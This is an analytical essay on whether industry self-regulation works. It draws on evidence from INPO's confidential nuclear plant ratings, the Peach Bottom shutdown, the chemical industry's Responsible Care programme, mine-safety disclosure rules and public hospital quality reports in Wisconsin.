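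GAO found a smaller but better documented loss. The NRC publishes notices that warn plants about potential safety problems, and at the time it issued about 90 a year. Over two years it dropped about 12 others, including one about wrong settings on a type of pressure-relief valve at three plants, because INPO had already warned the industry privately. So the public missed roughly one notice in sixteen, although plants still had to report the underlying events under separate rules. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections in 1991, but in 1982 the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

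The operators received the warnings about the valves, so this episode shows that the public lost information, not that the plants became less safe. Confidentiality would harm safety if a utility ignored a warning that public anger would have forced it to act on. The critics are reasonable to worry about this, because everyone in the private room has an interest in keeping the industry's troubles quiet. The members also fund INPO and supply its board, which is why the Union of Concerned Scientists, another critic, has questioned its impartiality.

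### Better plants, uncertain causes

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year, a figure called its capacity factor. By 2007, INPO reports, the median was above 91 percent. The typical plant had once shut down automatically about six times a year (seven in Wallace's slides), but most plants now went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

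Automatic shutdowns are the most useful of these figures for judging safety, since each one means that something went wrong and the protective systems had to work. Capacity factor mainly measures reliability. A well-run plant tends to score well on both, but an operator can raise a plant's capacity factor by postponing a repair.

These before-and-after figures cannot show how much INPO contributed, because every American operator joined at the start, leaving no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Operators gained decades of experience with designs that had been new to them, and several troubled reactors closed for good, which raised the average. From the late 1990s, some states stopped guaranteeing that utilities would recover their costs, which gave owners there more to gain from keeping their reactors running. Devanney adds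 that much of the rise in capacity factors during the 1980s came from demand catching up with an oversupply of power stations. Devanney nevertheless gives INPO much of the credit, and says the worst plants moved closer to the best. That pattern would fit a scheme that concentrates on poor performers, but the NRC also concentrates on them.

Supporters sometimes cite research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The research is a master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan built a computer simulation of how information moves through the industry and connected it to an existing model of a utility, to represent what the utility learns from INPO. Such a simulation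 can show how INPO might improve a plant and how the effects would build up, but it can't show that INPO did improve real plants, because the model is built so that the utility learns from INPO.

A narrower case gives a better sense of INPO's influence. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of main-generator failures that cut production or prolonged an outage doubled, and automatic shutdowns caused by generators rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began special visits to examine generators in 2004. Three years later, it could say only that the trend had stabilised and might be starting to improve. That result is modest, and the visits may not have caused it, since a bad run of failures often ends without any help.

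Confidentiality may make INPO's findings franker, but it also makes it hard to tell whether they do any good. The obvious way to find out would be to compare plants that just missed a good grade with plants that just earned one, much as Matthew Johnson compared employers on either side of OSHA's threshold for press releases. Outside researchers cannot do this while the grades are secret. Rees could study INPO's documents only because one member, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was a federal agency and had to release them.

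INPO has missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO, which had been evaluating American plants for two decades, later blamed shortcomings in the plant's safety culture, which its teams are supposed to detect. The NRC's public ratings did no better, having placed Davis-Besse in the top category shortly before the discovery. INPO sent every station a report on the failure, had managers and supervisors discuss it as a case study, and checked how each station had responded.

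The scheme is also easier to accept because it can save firms money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or a little under $1 million each. Leaving inflation aside, INPO would pay for itself if it prevented one shutdown per reactor each decade. Much of what it asks for therefore saves money as well as reducing danger. This makes its record weaker evidence that peers can persuade a firm to accept precautions that only cost money, such as delaying a profitable product.

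### An INPO for offshore drilling

On April 20, 2010, an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge spill. The commission that investigated it proposed that the oil industry set up a safety institute modelled on INPO, because it thought oil companies had the same reason as nuclear utilities to watch one another. Early reports after the spill said that insurance premiums for deepwater rigs had risen by up to 50 percent, an example of shared fate in which one company's accident raises costs for the others.

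The commission also had evidence that the danger did not simply come with the work. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. Government inspectors could not make American waters as safe on their own, because they were unlikely ever to match the industry's expertise or salaries. INPO, by contrast, pays its staff what the industry pays and borrows experts from its members. The government controls the oil under federal waters, so it could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling there.

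Under the commission's design, institute staff and experts on loan would audit each company. Companies might have to report their scores to their directors and insurers. The institute would start with the riskiest operations because there were far more offshore installations than nuclear sites.

The commission expected peer review to be harder to set up among oil companies. Nuclear utilities run a small number of known designs at fixed sites, whereas oil companies keep moving to new places and trying new equipment. Oil companies also range from global corporations to small independent drillers, and an inspector from a rival might learn something valuable. The companies worried, too, that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. The commission noted that the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, so the oil industry's fragmentation need not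 be permanent.

Ellis is more pessimistic, asking in the presentation's subtitle why INPO "can't" be replicated and answering that nuclear utilities were regional businesses with less competition, nearly identical technology and no trade secrets to protect. Medicine, oil refining and oil exploration had all looked into the idea. Competition seems the most serious difference. A utility in Georgia loses no customers when it sends its best engineers to rescue a plant in Ohio, but an oil company that rescues a rival may help it win the next lease.

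The commission's firmest condition was that the institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes many of the industry's technical standards but is also its main lobbyist. INPO, by contrast, does not promote nuclear power. In 2011 the industry created a safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety, but API set it up within its own organisation. The center accredits the auditors who check companies' safety-management systems. The industry had moved faster to prepare for the next spill. By July 2010 four of the largest companies had founded the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to equipment for capturing oil from a blown-out well. That equipment may limit the damage from an accident, but it doesn't help identify the company most likely to cause one.

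### INPO and the new reactor companies

INPO has moved from occasional inspections towards continuous monitoring. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place said that all the stations INPO works with had begun reporting the same data about three years earlier, and that utilities could compare their performance with the rest of the industry. INPO now sorts stations into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70 percent of stations are in the category for those needing the least, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. Place did not say whether these categories have replaced the grades from 1 to 5.

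The government is also relying more on INPO. The NRC, which makes its inspection results public, plans to inspect power plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended such plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If so, the public cannot read the results of the most thorough inspections of American reactors.

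Some companies hoping to build the next generation of reactors have not joined INPO's programme for suppliers. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to it. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. INPO was doing better among established manufacturers and had 11 reactor vendors in the programme, but exchanging information with INPO does not commit a supplier to having its plants graded.

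The newcomers resemble oil companies more than they resemble the utilities of 1979. They compete with one another, their designs differ, and they guard their intellectual property so closely that INPO has to sign nondisclosure agreements before some of them will talk. They have also not lived through an accident together. Place argues, as Rees did, that a serious failure at any plant would hurt the whole industry. Insurers may prove more persuasive, since they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

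## The case that voluntary schemes fail without sanctions

A federal regulator and an insurer back INPO's grades. The American chemical industry also set up a scheme to police itself after a disaster. Under that scheme, called Responsible Care, neither the industry nor anyone outside it punished firms that ignored the code. People who doubt that industries can regulate themselves take much of their evidence from its record.

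### Why a good name attracts bad firms

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, set out the sceptics' argument. A respected scheme improves its members' reputations. Firms with bad records benefit most from this, because they already face pressure from campaigners, inspectors and lawyers. If the scheme cannot turn these firms away, they will join to hide their poor performance. Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs in health insurance, where the people keenest to buy cover tend to be ill.

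Once a firm joins a voluntary scheme, it benefits from the scheme's good name whether or not it follows its code. If nobody checks, the firm can adopt the code on paper and save the money it would have spent on complying. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the consequences.

Careful firms suffer too, because a shared code makes members look alike. Without one, each firm would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn from the differences. King and Lenox call the shared code a "smoke screen". Suppose a scheme has five careful members and five careless ones. An outsider who cannot tell them apart has to assume that each is as likely to be careless as careful, so the careful firms look worse than they are and the careless ones look better. A careful firm gains nothing by announcing that it is careful, since the others can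 announce the same thing. Membership also protects a careless firm after an accident, because the firm can argue in court that it followed accepted practice.

### What chemical companies promised

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Bhopal disaster caused much of the decline, and the industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

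Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents in chemical processes, workers' health, emergency planning with local residents, transport, and the safe use of products by customers. They required certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

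Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them". One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Checks did become stricter over time. The table follows the account by Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), except for its last row.

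| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Companies assess themselves, and only a hired consultant sees each company's result |
| 1994 | Companies may invite a team of industry managers and local residents to verify their management systems |
| 1996 | The association sets a deadline of 1999 and gives a board committee the names of companies that lag |
| 1998 | Each company must set at least one goal and report its progress publicly |
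| 2000 | The board decides to rank members on parts of the code and show them the ranking |
| 2005 | Certification by outside auditors becomes compulsory |

For the scheme's first seven years, then, not even the association's own board knew which members were behind.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test of one of the promises. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about their environmental and safety policies, which the code obliged them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

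### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using emissions reports from the Toxic Release Inventory. Their sample contained 3,606 plants and roughly 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals that trigger an emergency at smaller spill sizes, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated normal yearly emissions for a plant of a given size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

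Members were dirtier than comparable firms in 1990, as adverse selection predicts. Over the next six years their scores also improved more slowly than those of non-members. The scheme may not have caused this, since members may have been firms that found pollution harder to cut. To allow for this, King and Lenox compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left. Firms still improved more slowly as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. So few firms joined or left in those years that the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

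Another of their comparisons reflects worse on the scheme. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. This gap remains when King and Lenox control for lasting differences between firms. However, the comparison includes only three years before the scheme, and a plant's total emissions also depend on how much it produces.

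King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to firms outside the scheme, which would explain why those firms began improving faster. If so, Responsible Care did some good by indirectly pushing non-members to improve, but this makes its members look worse by comparison. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed plants until 2001 and criticised the output figures King and Lenox had used to estimate plants' size. Plants reported each year's production as a ratio to the previous year's, but a plant whose output had fallen 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

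They also used a different method to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. They looked for circumstances that would make a firm more likely to belong without affecting pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care would then cost Dow less, because it already has to do part of what the program requires. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, even though the pressure in New Jersey did not make it cleaner. The researchers could estimate the effect of membership itself by focusing on membership explained by such circumstances.

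The method goes wrong if Dow uses in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, although in this example the error would make the scheme look better than it is. For firms with only one plant, the researchers relied on other clues, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This is less convincing, because firms that joined the association early may differ from the rest in lasting ways that also affect how much they pollute.

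In the version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants, plants owned by Responsible Care members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership set a plant back by roughly four years. In an earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, the main estimate was only a 5 percent rise in air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The difference between versions is a good reason to doubt the exact figure, and even whether Responsible Care made pollution worse. But neither version supports the claim that it reduced pollution appreciably.

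The draft also helps to separate adverse selection from moral hazard. In a simple comparison, members' pollution per employee was about 24 percent higher than that of similar non-members. Correcting for firms' choice to join reduced the gap to 5 percent, so most of it came from the kind of firm that joined rather than from what firms did after joining.

Even so, most of these firms were already in the trade association when it imposed the Responsible Care code on its members, so they had not joined to hide behind the code. In the draft's data, firms that were members in 1988 and 1989 account for 89 percent of the yearly observations on members' plants. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join afterwards or that clean ones were leaving. The scheme had a disproportionate share of polluters, but most of them seem to have come from the association's existing membership.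 A better test of the theory would be a scheme that starts with no members and that firms can join without also joining a lobby.

### What peer pressure may have achieved

Defenders reply that executives disciplined one another without formal penalties. Chief executives had to sign their companies' reports, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describe how the heads of leading firms pressed laggards at quarterly regional meetings. Nash reports that some companies resigned from the association under this pressure. That suggests the pressure was unpleasant, but resigning to escape it does not make a company safer.

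Nash also summarises researchers' 1995 interviews at 16 mid-sized member companies. Some said the code had changed little except their paperwork, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking". All 16 had started to audit the safety of the firms that carried their chemicals. Companies were apparently more willing to impose the code on their business partners than on themselves.

The defenders have better evidence on accidents. Responsible Care began as a response to Bhopal, and plant managers may well have taken its safety codes more seriously than its pollution code. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other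 plants. But members tended to run larger and more hazardous plants, so the researchers estimated how many accidents those plants would have had outside the scheme.

To estimate the effect of membership, the study needed a reason for joining that had nothing to do with accidents. It used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the Clean Air Act already required it to control. A firm with a large share gives up little by promising to pollute less, so it is more likely to join, and chimney filters should not prevent falls or explosions inside the plant. By this estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Among accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of the code, it prevented 5.75 per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 85.9 percent.

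Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides give the accident rates that the method implies members' plants would have had outside the scheme. The rate is 4.31 per 100 plants for all accidents but 6.70 for process and code-related accidents alone, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The results are also significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply.

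A second method, which compares each member's plant with a similar plant outside the scheme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Relative to members' actual accident rate, that is a fall of roughly 30 percent, which is far easier to believe. The researchers value even this smaller reduction at $180 million a year. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, but a moderate safety benefit seems more likely than none.

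The same scheme could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that firms can improve safety through cheap changes, such as closer attention from senior managers and plant self-audits, and that fewer accidents lower their insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals. On this account, peer pressure worked where firms already had their own reasons to act. It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from peer pressure, since members were signing reports, auditing their plants and trading advice at the same time.

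The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. They suggest that the gains came early, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

Responsible Care may have served its members well in another way. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the scheme existed. A defender can read the decrease as a reward for real improvement, but a successful smoke screen would produce the same result. King and Lenox note that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, unlike fishermen who share a fishing ground. Fishermen have to leave enough fish in the water, whereas a trade association can help its members by changing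 what the public believes.

### Outside auditors

In 2002 the association began to rebuild the scheme. Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of it, told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the programme was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously. Another reason for change was that companies could by then meet most of their voluntary promises by obeying the law. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that American law required 75 percent of what Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13 percent in 1988.

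From 2005, accredited outside auditors had to inspect each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Outside inspection should have been a good remedy for moral hazard, and the White House accord on AI includes it too.

Two studies compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Both studies allowed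 for the possibility that firms with particular characteristics had chosen to join.

The finding on accidents is weaker than it sounds. The 2014 draft of that study covers 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants, and with so few, a useful improvement could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also lacked membership lists for 2002 to 2004. The association refused their repeated requests for the lists, although supporters of Responsible Care had once promoted the scheme with the words "Don't trust us, track us". The researchers therefore had to assume that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout.

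Emissions are easier to measure, and the published study found no effect on them on average. The 2013 draft contains one hint of a benefit, because members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants in 2009 and 2010, after every member had completed its first audit. But those years followed a deep recession, which may have affected large producers differently.

Certification probably disappointed in large part because auditors check whether a company has a system for setting goals, tracking progress and correcting mistakes, not how much it pollutes. A company with modest goals can still have an excellent system. As far as the record shows, no auditor's report led to a serious penalty, and by 2013 the association had still never expelled a member for failing to comply. Certification therefore tested the effect of adding an inspection of paperwork and procedures, and nobody has yet tested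 Responsible Care with real sanctions.

King had been more hopeful in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he credited the association with responding constructively and cited research suggesting that its members had become more likely to run environmental systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research appeared in 2005, the first year of compulsory certification, so it cannot have measured the auditors' effect.

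### What the sceptics would accept

Few of the sceptics want industries to give up voluntary schemes. King and Lenox propose that a voluntary standard can work if "informed outsiders" punish firms that break it. Members might protect friends or use penalties against rivals, and punishing each other carries an antitrust risk. King and Lenox suggest a government regulator, like the one that backs INPO, or an independent certifier. Journalists and campaign groups could also fill this role by publishing firms' results and leaving the punishment to the public or to regulators.

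Being informed is the harder requirement to meet. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because American law makes chemical plants report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. The sceptics therefore see compulsory reporting as part of what makes a voluntary scheme work.

The Australian legal scholar Neil Gunningham reached a similar view from interviews and documents in Australia and the United States. In *Policing Pollution* (1994), he argues that big multinationals have good reason to take Responsible Care seriously, since the public can easily link a chemical disaster to the plant's owner. Smaller firms have less reputation to lose, and all firms face pressure for quick profits. Gunningham recommends co-regulation, in which the industry runs its code under government oversight, together with independent audits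 and a legal right for residents to know what nearby plants are doing.

Expulsion is an awkward sanction for a trade association because it depends on members' fees, and a company that leaves still benefits from much of the association's lobbying. But Nash found that the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and deliver them to customers, made inspections by outside auditors compulsory in 1998 and expelled nine companies that refused them.

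The distributors could be strict because their suppliers were even stricter. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and several manufacturers had stopped using distributors that fell short. Distributors were tired of a separate audit from each supplier and preferred a single audit that every supplier would trust. For the most hazardous chemicals, 18 manufacturers paid for a further inspection, which covered how workers actually unloaded a truck as well as whether the company had a written procedure.

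Nash concludes that a code may work best when large, well-known companies enforce it on the firms that depend on them for business. Carmakers were starting to put similar pressure on chemical manufacturers. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their direct suppliers to obtain an international environmental certificate, and Ford doubted that Responsible Care's own verification was an adequate substitute. Customers that large can punish a supplier without a trade association's approval. When Nash wrote, however, researchers had not yet tested whether the distributors' stricter rules had made distributors safer. The distributors' association also kept the names of expelled companies secret, so a customer who did not ask for proof of membership could keep buying from them.

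## Whether a bad rating moves a board without a regulator behind it

Supporters and sceptics of peer ratings disagree first about how much of INPO's influence comes from its ratings and how much from the federal agency that can close a plant. At one American plant, INPO's private warnings, the agency's shutdown order and an appeal to the company's directors came one after another, so it is possible to see roughly what followed each.

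The plant was Peach Bottom, a two-reactor station in southern Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company operated. The fullest account is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote on January 11, 1988, to a special committee of the company's board. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter, Austin (1988). Pate was making a case against the company's management, but he attached INPO's original papers, and the company did not dispute the history.

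### Three years of private warnings

INPO inspected Peach Bottom in December 1984 and found that its performance was declining. Its team told the company's most senior executives that plant managers were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they expected their superiors to overrule them. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, listed 431 shortcomings and rated the plant 5, the lowest of its five categories. Of the 44 plants it had evaluated since the previous visit, only three others had done as badly. INPO later treated a 5 as grounds for a shutdown, but it then called the category "marginal", and Peach Bottom stayed open.

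The executives came to the January 1986 exit meeting ready to challenge the findings. They won four or five of the arguments, and the discussion focused on those. The following week, Pate wrote to the chief executive, Lee Everett, that the company was using its knowledge to defend the status quo and that nothing would change until Everett personally acknowledged that it had to. Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response and that its objections were meant to help INPO improve its inspections. He also promised not to rest until INPO rated Peach Bottom among the best.

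The company did respond. Austin describes one improvement programme in 1985 and a broader one in 1986, after a meeting with the NRC. The company also put the manager of Limerick, its newer and better plant, in charge of both plants, and reorganised its nuclear management when two senior executives retired. INPO raised Peach Bottom to category 4 after an evaluation in October 1986. Yet the number of long-standing problems fell only from 26 in 1984 to 25 in 1985 and 23 in 1986.

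On March 31, 1987, less than six months after that evaluation, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on shift. The decisive report came from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO or an NRC inspector. The company had hired the engineers to make the control room more professional, and they went to the NRC after complaining to the company's managers without effect. In the company's internal interviews, witnesses described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands. At least one recalled a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

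INPO's inspectors had seen smaller signs of this. In 1985 they found operators reading unauthorised material, and in April 1986 they watched a technical adviser kick a reactor operator behind the knee while supervisors did nothing. INPO still raised the grade six months later, so a director who followed only the grade would have felt reassured shortly before the shutdown.

The regulator's earlier warnings had failed too, so this was not simply a case of a private rating failing where a regulator succeeded. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) records that an inspector saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985. A year later the agency criticised the company's management and proposed a fine, after three earlier fines for violations that involved staff errors. A chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert puts the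 1986 fine at $200,000. It also puts the cost of replacement electricity during the shutdown at $5 million a month, which makes the fine equal to about one day of that cost.

### The letter to the directors

In Pate's chronology, INPO deals only with executives until August 28, 1987, when the board's special committee asks for a briefing. There is no sign that INPO had taken its concerns to the directors before then, so the earlier warnings are evidence about whether a bad rating moves a chief executive, but are little evidence about whether it moves a board.

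By August the company had removed the plant manager, several supervisors and some operators from their jobs, but nobody at head office. Its recovery plan offered the operators attitude training and psychological assessment. Pate told the committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. He also thought the NRC might well approve a restart under this plan, so INPO was asking for more than it expected the regulator to require.

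The directors needed to hear about the problems from somebody other than their executives. In September the president, John Austin, told Pate that an outside consultancy had found that the problems were confined to the plant. The next day the head of the consultancy told Pate that they came from head office, and that he had made this clear to Everett and Austin weeks earlier. Pate did not accuse either man of lying, but took the episode as another sign that senior managers could not face their own part in the failure.

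Pressure on the company grew that autumn. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the executives at a public meeting on September 14. An NRC spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that it was the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard Zech give. INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned it to category 5. In October the NRC suspended its review of the recovery plan, and the company announced a reorganisation the next day. Everett then asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

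Pate's January 1988 letter included copies for every director. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", complained that nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable for it, and urged the board to bring in managers from outside. He also asked the company to show the letter to the NRC's leaders, the industry's mutual insurer and the other utilities that co-owned the plant.

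Austin sent INPO's letter to the NRC on January 29, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". Four days later the company announced that he would take early retirement. In *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report*, NRC official Linville (1988) describes the change as a response to the letter. Paquette (1988) informed the NRC that the board had elected two replacements in March. Joseph Paquette, who had left the company two years earlier for a Michigan utility, became president. Corbin McNeill, whom a co-owner of the plant had lent to the company, took over its nuclear operations.

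Everett announced that he would retire as chairman and chief executive after the annual meeting on April 13. The board still planned to keep him as a director and chairman of its executive committee. In September, according to Three Mile Island Alert, the directors voted not to block shareholders' lawsuits that accused Everett and Austin of mismanagement. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported a month later that Everett had resigned from the board.

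Austin was largely right that the letter contained little new. The committee had heard its central criticism in August and again in December. Pate had since added the results of the autumn inspections and details from the internal interviews, which Austin had at first resisted showing INPO. The bigger change was that, once the letter went out, the directors knew their regulator, insurer and business partners could all see INPO's judgement that the responsible executives were still in charge. That is probably why a criticism that had prompted no action in August led to the president's removal within a month in January.

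The shutdown made the complaint expensive to ignore, reportedly costing the company $58 million by late January. The company had also confirmed, in the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Joint Stipulation*, that it would not claim the cost of replacement power for outages caused solely by the NRC's order. The plant did not begin to restart until April 1989, and a newspaper estimate puts the final cost at about $250 million, 200 times the $1.25 million fine the NRC proposed in 1988.

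Neither the rating nor the shutdown had been enough to remove the company's leaders. INPO gave Peach Bottom the same grade in January 1986, with an equally blunt letter to Everett, and he and Austin kept their jobs. Plant staff lost their jobs within months because of the shutdown, but ten months passed before anyone at head office left. The letter to the directors probably decided who left and how soon. INPO did not write to the directors while the reactors were still earning money, so nobody can tell from this one case whether a letter would have worked then.

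### Mine records that were already public

The Peach Bottom case suggests that the same information can have more effect when it reaches different readers. A law on American mines is a better test of this, because it changed where companies reported their safety records without making any new information public.

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Jay Rockefeller, one of the state's senators, added a clause to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that oversees those markets, to include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports, including serious citations, proposed fines and deaths. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the company also had to file a notice for investors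 within four business days.

The government's mine-safety agency already published this information on its website, usually within a day of an inspection. But the site ranked only 54,506th in traffic among American websites, and it listed records by mine, so an investor who wanted to judge a company had to find all of its mines and add up the results.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, studied 151 companies that had to follow the new rule. They compared changes at these companies' mines with changes at mines whose owners were not registered with the commission. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue. (The working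 paper's abstract gives 0.9 percent as the fall in productivity itself, which is a different quantity.)

Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups of mines had followed similar trends since 2000 and had reacted alike to a 2006 mine-safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. This makes it less likely that the registered companies became more careful because public anger after the disaster hit them harder, rather than because of the rule. If inspectors had become lenient and recorded serious violations as minor ones, which companies did not have to report to investors, minor citations should have increased, but they did not.

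Investors did respond to notices of imminent danger. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41 percent around the time of a notice, or $4.1 million for a company worth $1 billion. The median fall was about half that. Mutual funds reduced their holdings in quarters with a notice, and funds that advertised socially responsible investing reduced them most. Investors reacted more strongly to a citation in one of these notices than to a citation that appeared only on the agency's website.

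The falling share price may not be the whole explanation. Directors of American companies sign the annual report, so the rule also put the safety record in a document they were personally responsible for. Christensen and colleagues do not separate the effect of frightened investors from the effect of directors reading the figures for the first time.

The study shows what publicity adds to regulation. Inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year, whoever owned it, and could fine the owner or close the mine. They also wrote the citations that investors read. The result fits the earlier evidence that ratings reduce pollution most in heavily regulated industries. The study doesn't show what would happen if a company had to publish a poor grade from a rater with no power to inspect it.

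### Public and private reports for Wisconsin hospitals

Hospitals in Wisconsin come closer to that situation. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of Madison-area employers that buys health care together, published a report called *QualityCounts*. It rated 24 hospitals on whether they had more or fewer deaths and complications than expected, given how ill their patients were. Its layout made the best and worst hospitals easy to spot. The Alliance put the report in the local newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

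Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used Wisconsin's other general hospitals for comparison, randomly assigning them to receive either their own results privately or no report. Nine months later, the researchers asked managers what their hospitals were doing to improve. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) examined the hospitals' results after two years. Most of the evidence comes from maternity care, where scores varied most.

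| Maternity care | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of improvement work under way after nine months, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low scorers working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers whose score was still low after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Slightly under two-thirds of 12 |

The haemorrhage figures are striking, but they cover only 34 hospitals and rely on managers' accounts of their own work. They represent about seven hospitals in the public group, four in the private group and one in the group without a report. The two-year results are more persuasive because they come from patient records. Some low scorers would have improved by chance, but that should have happened in all three groups.

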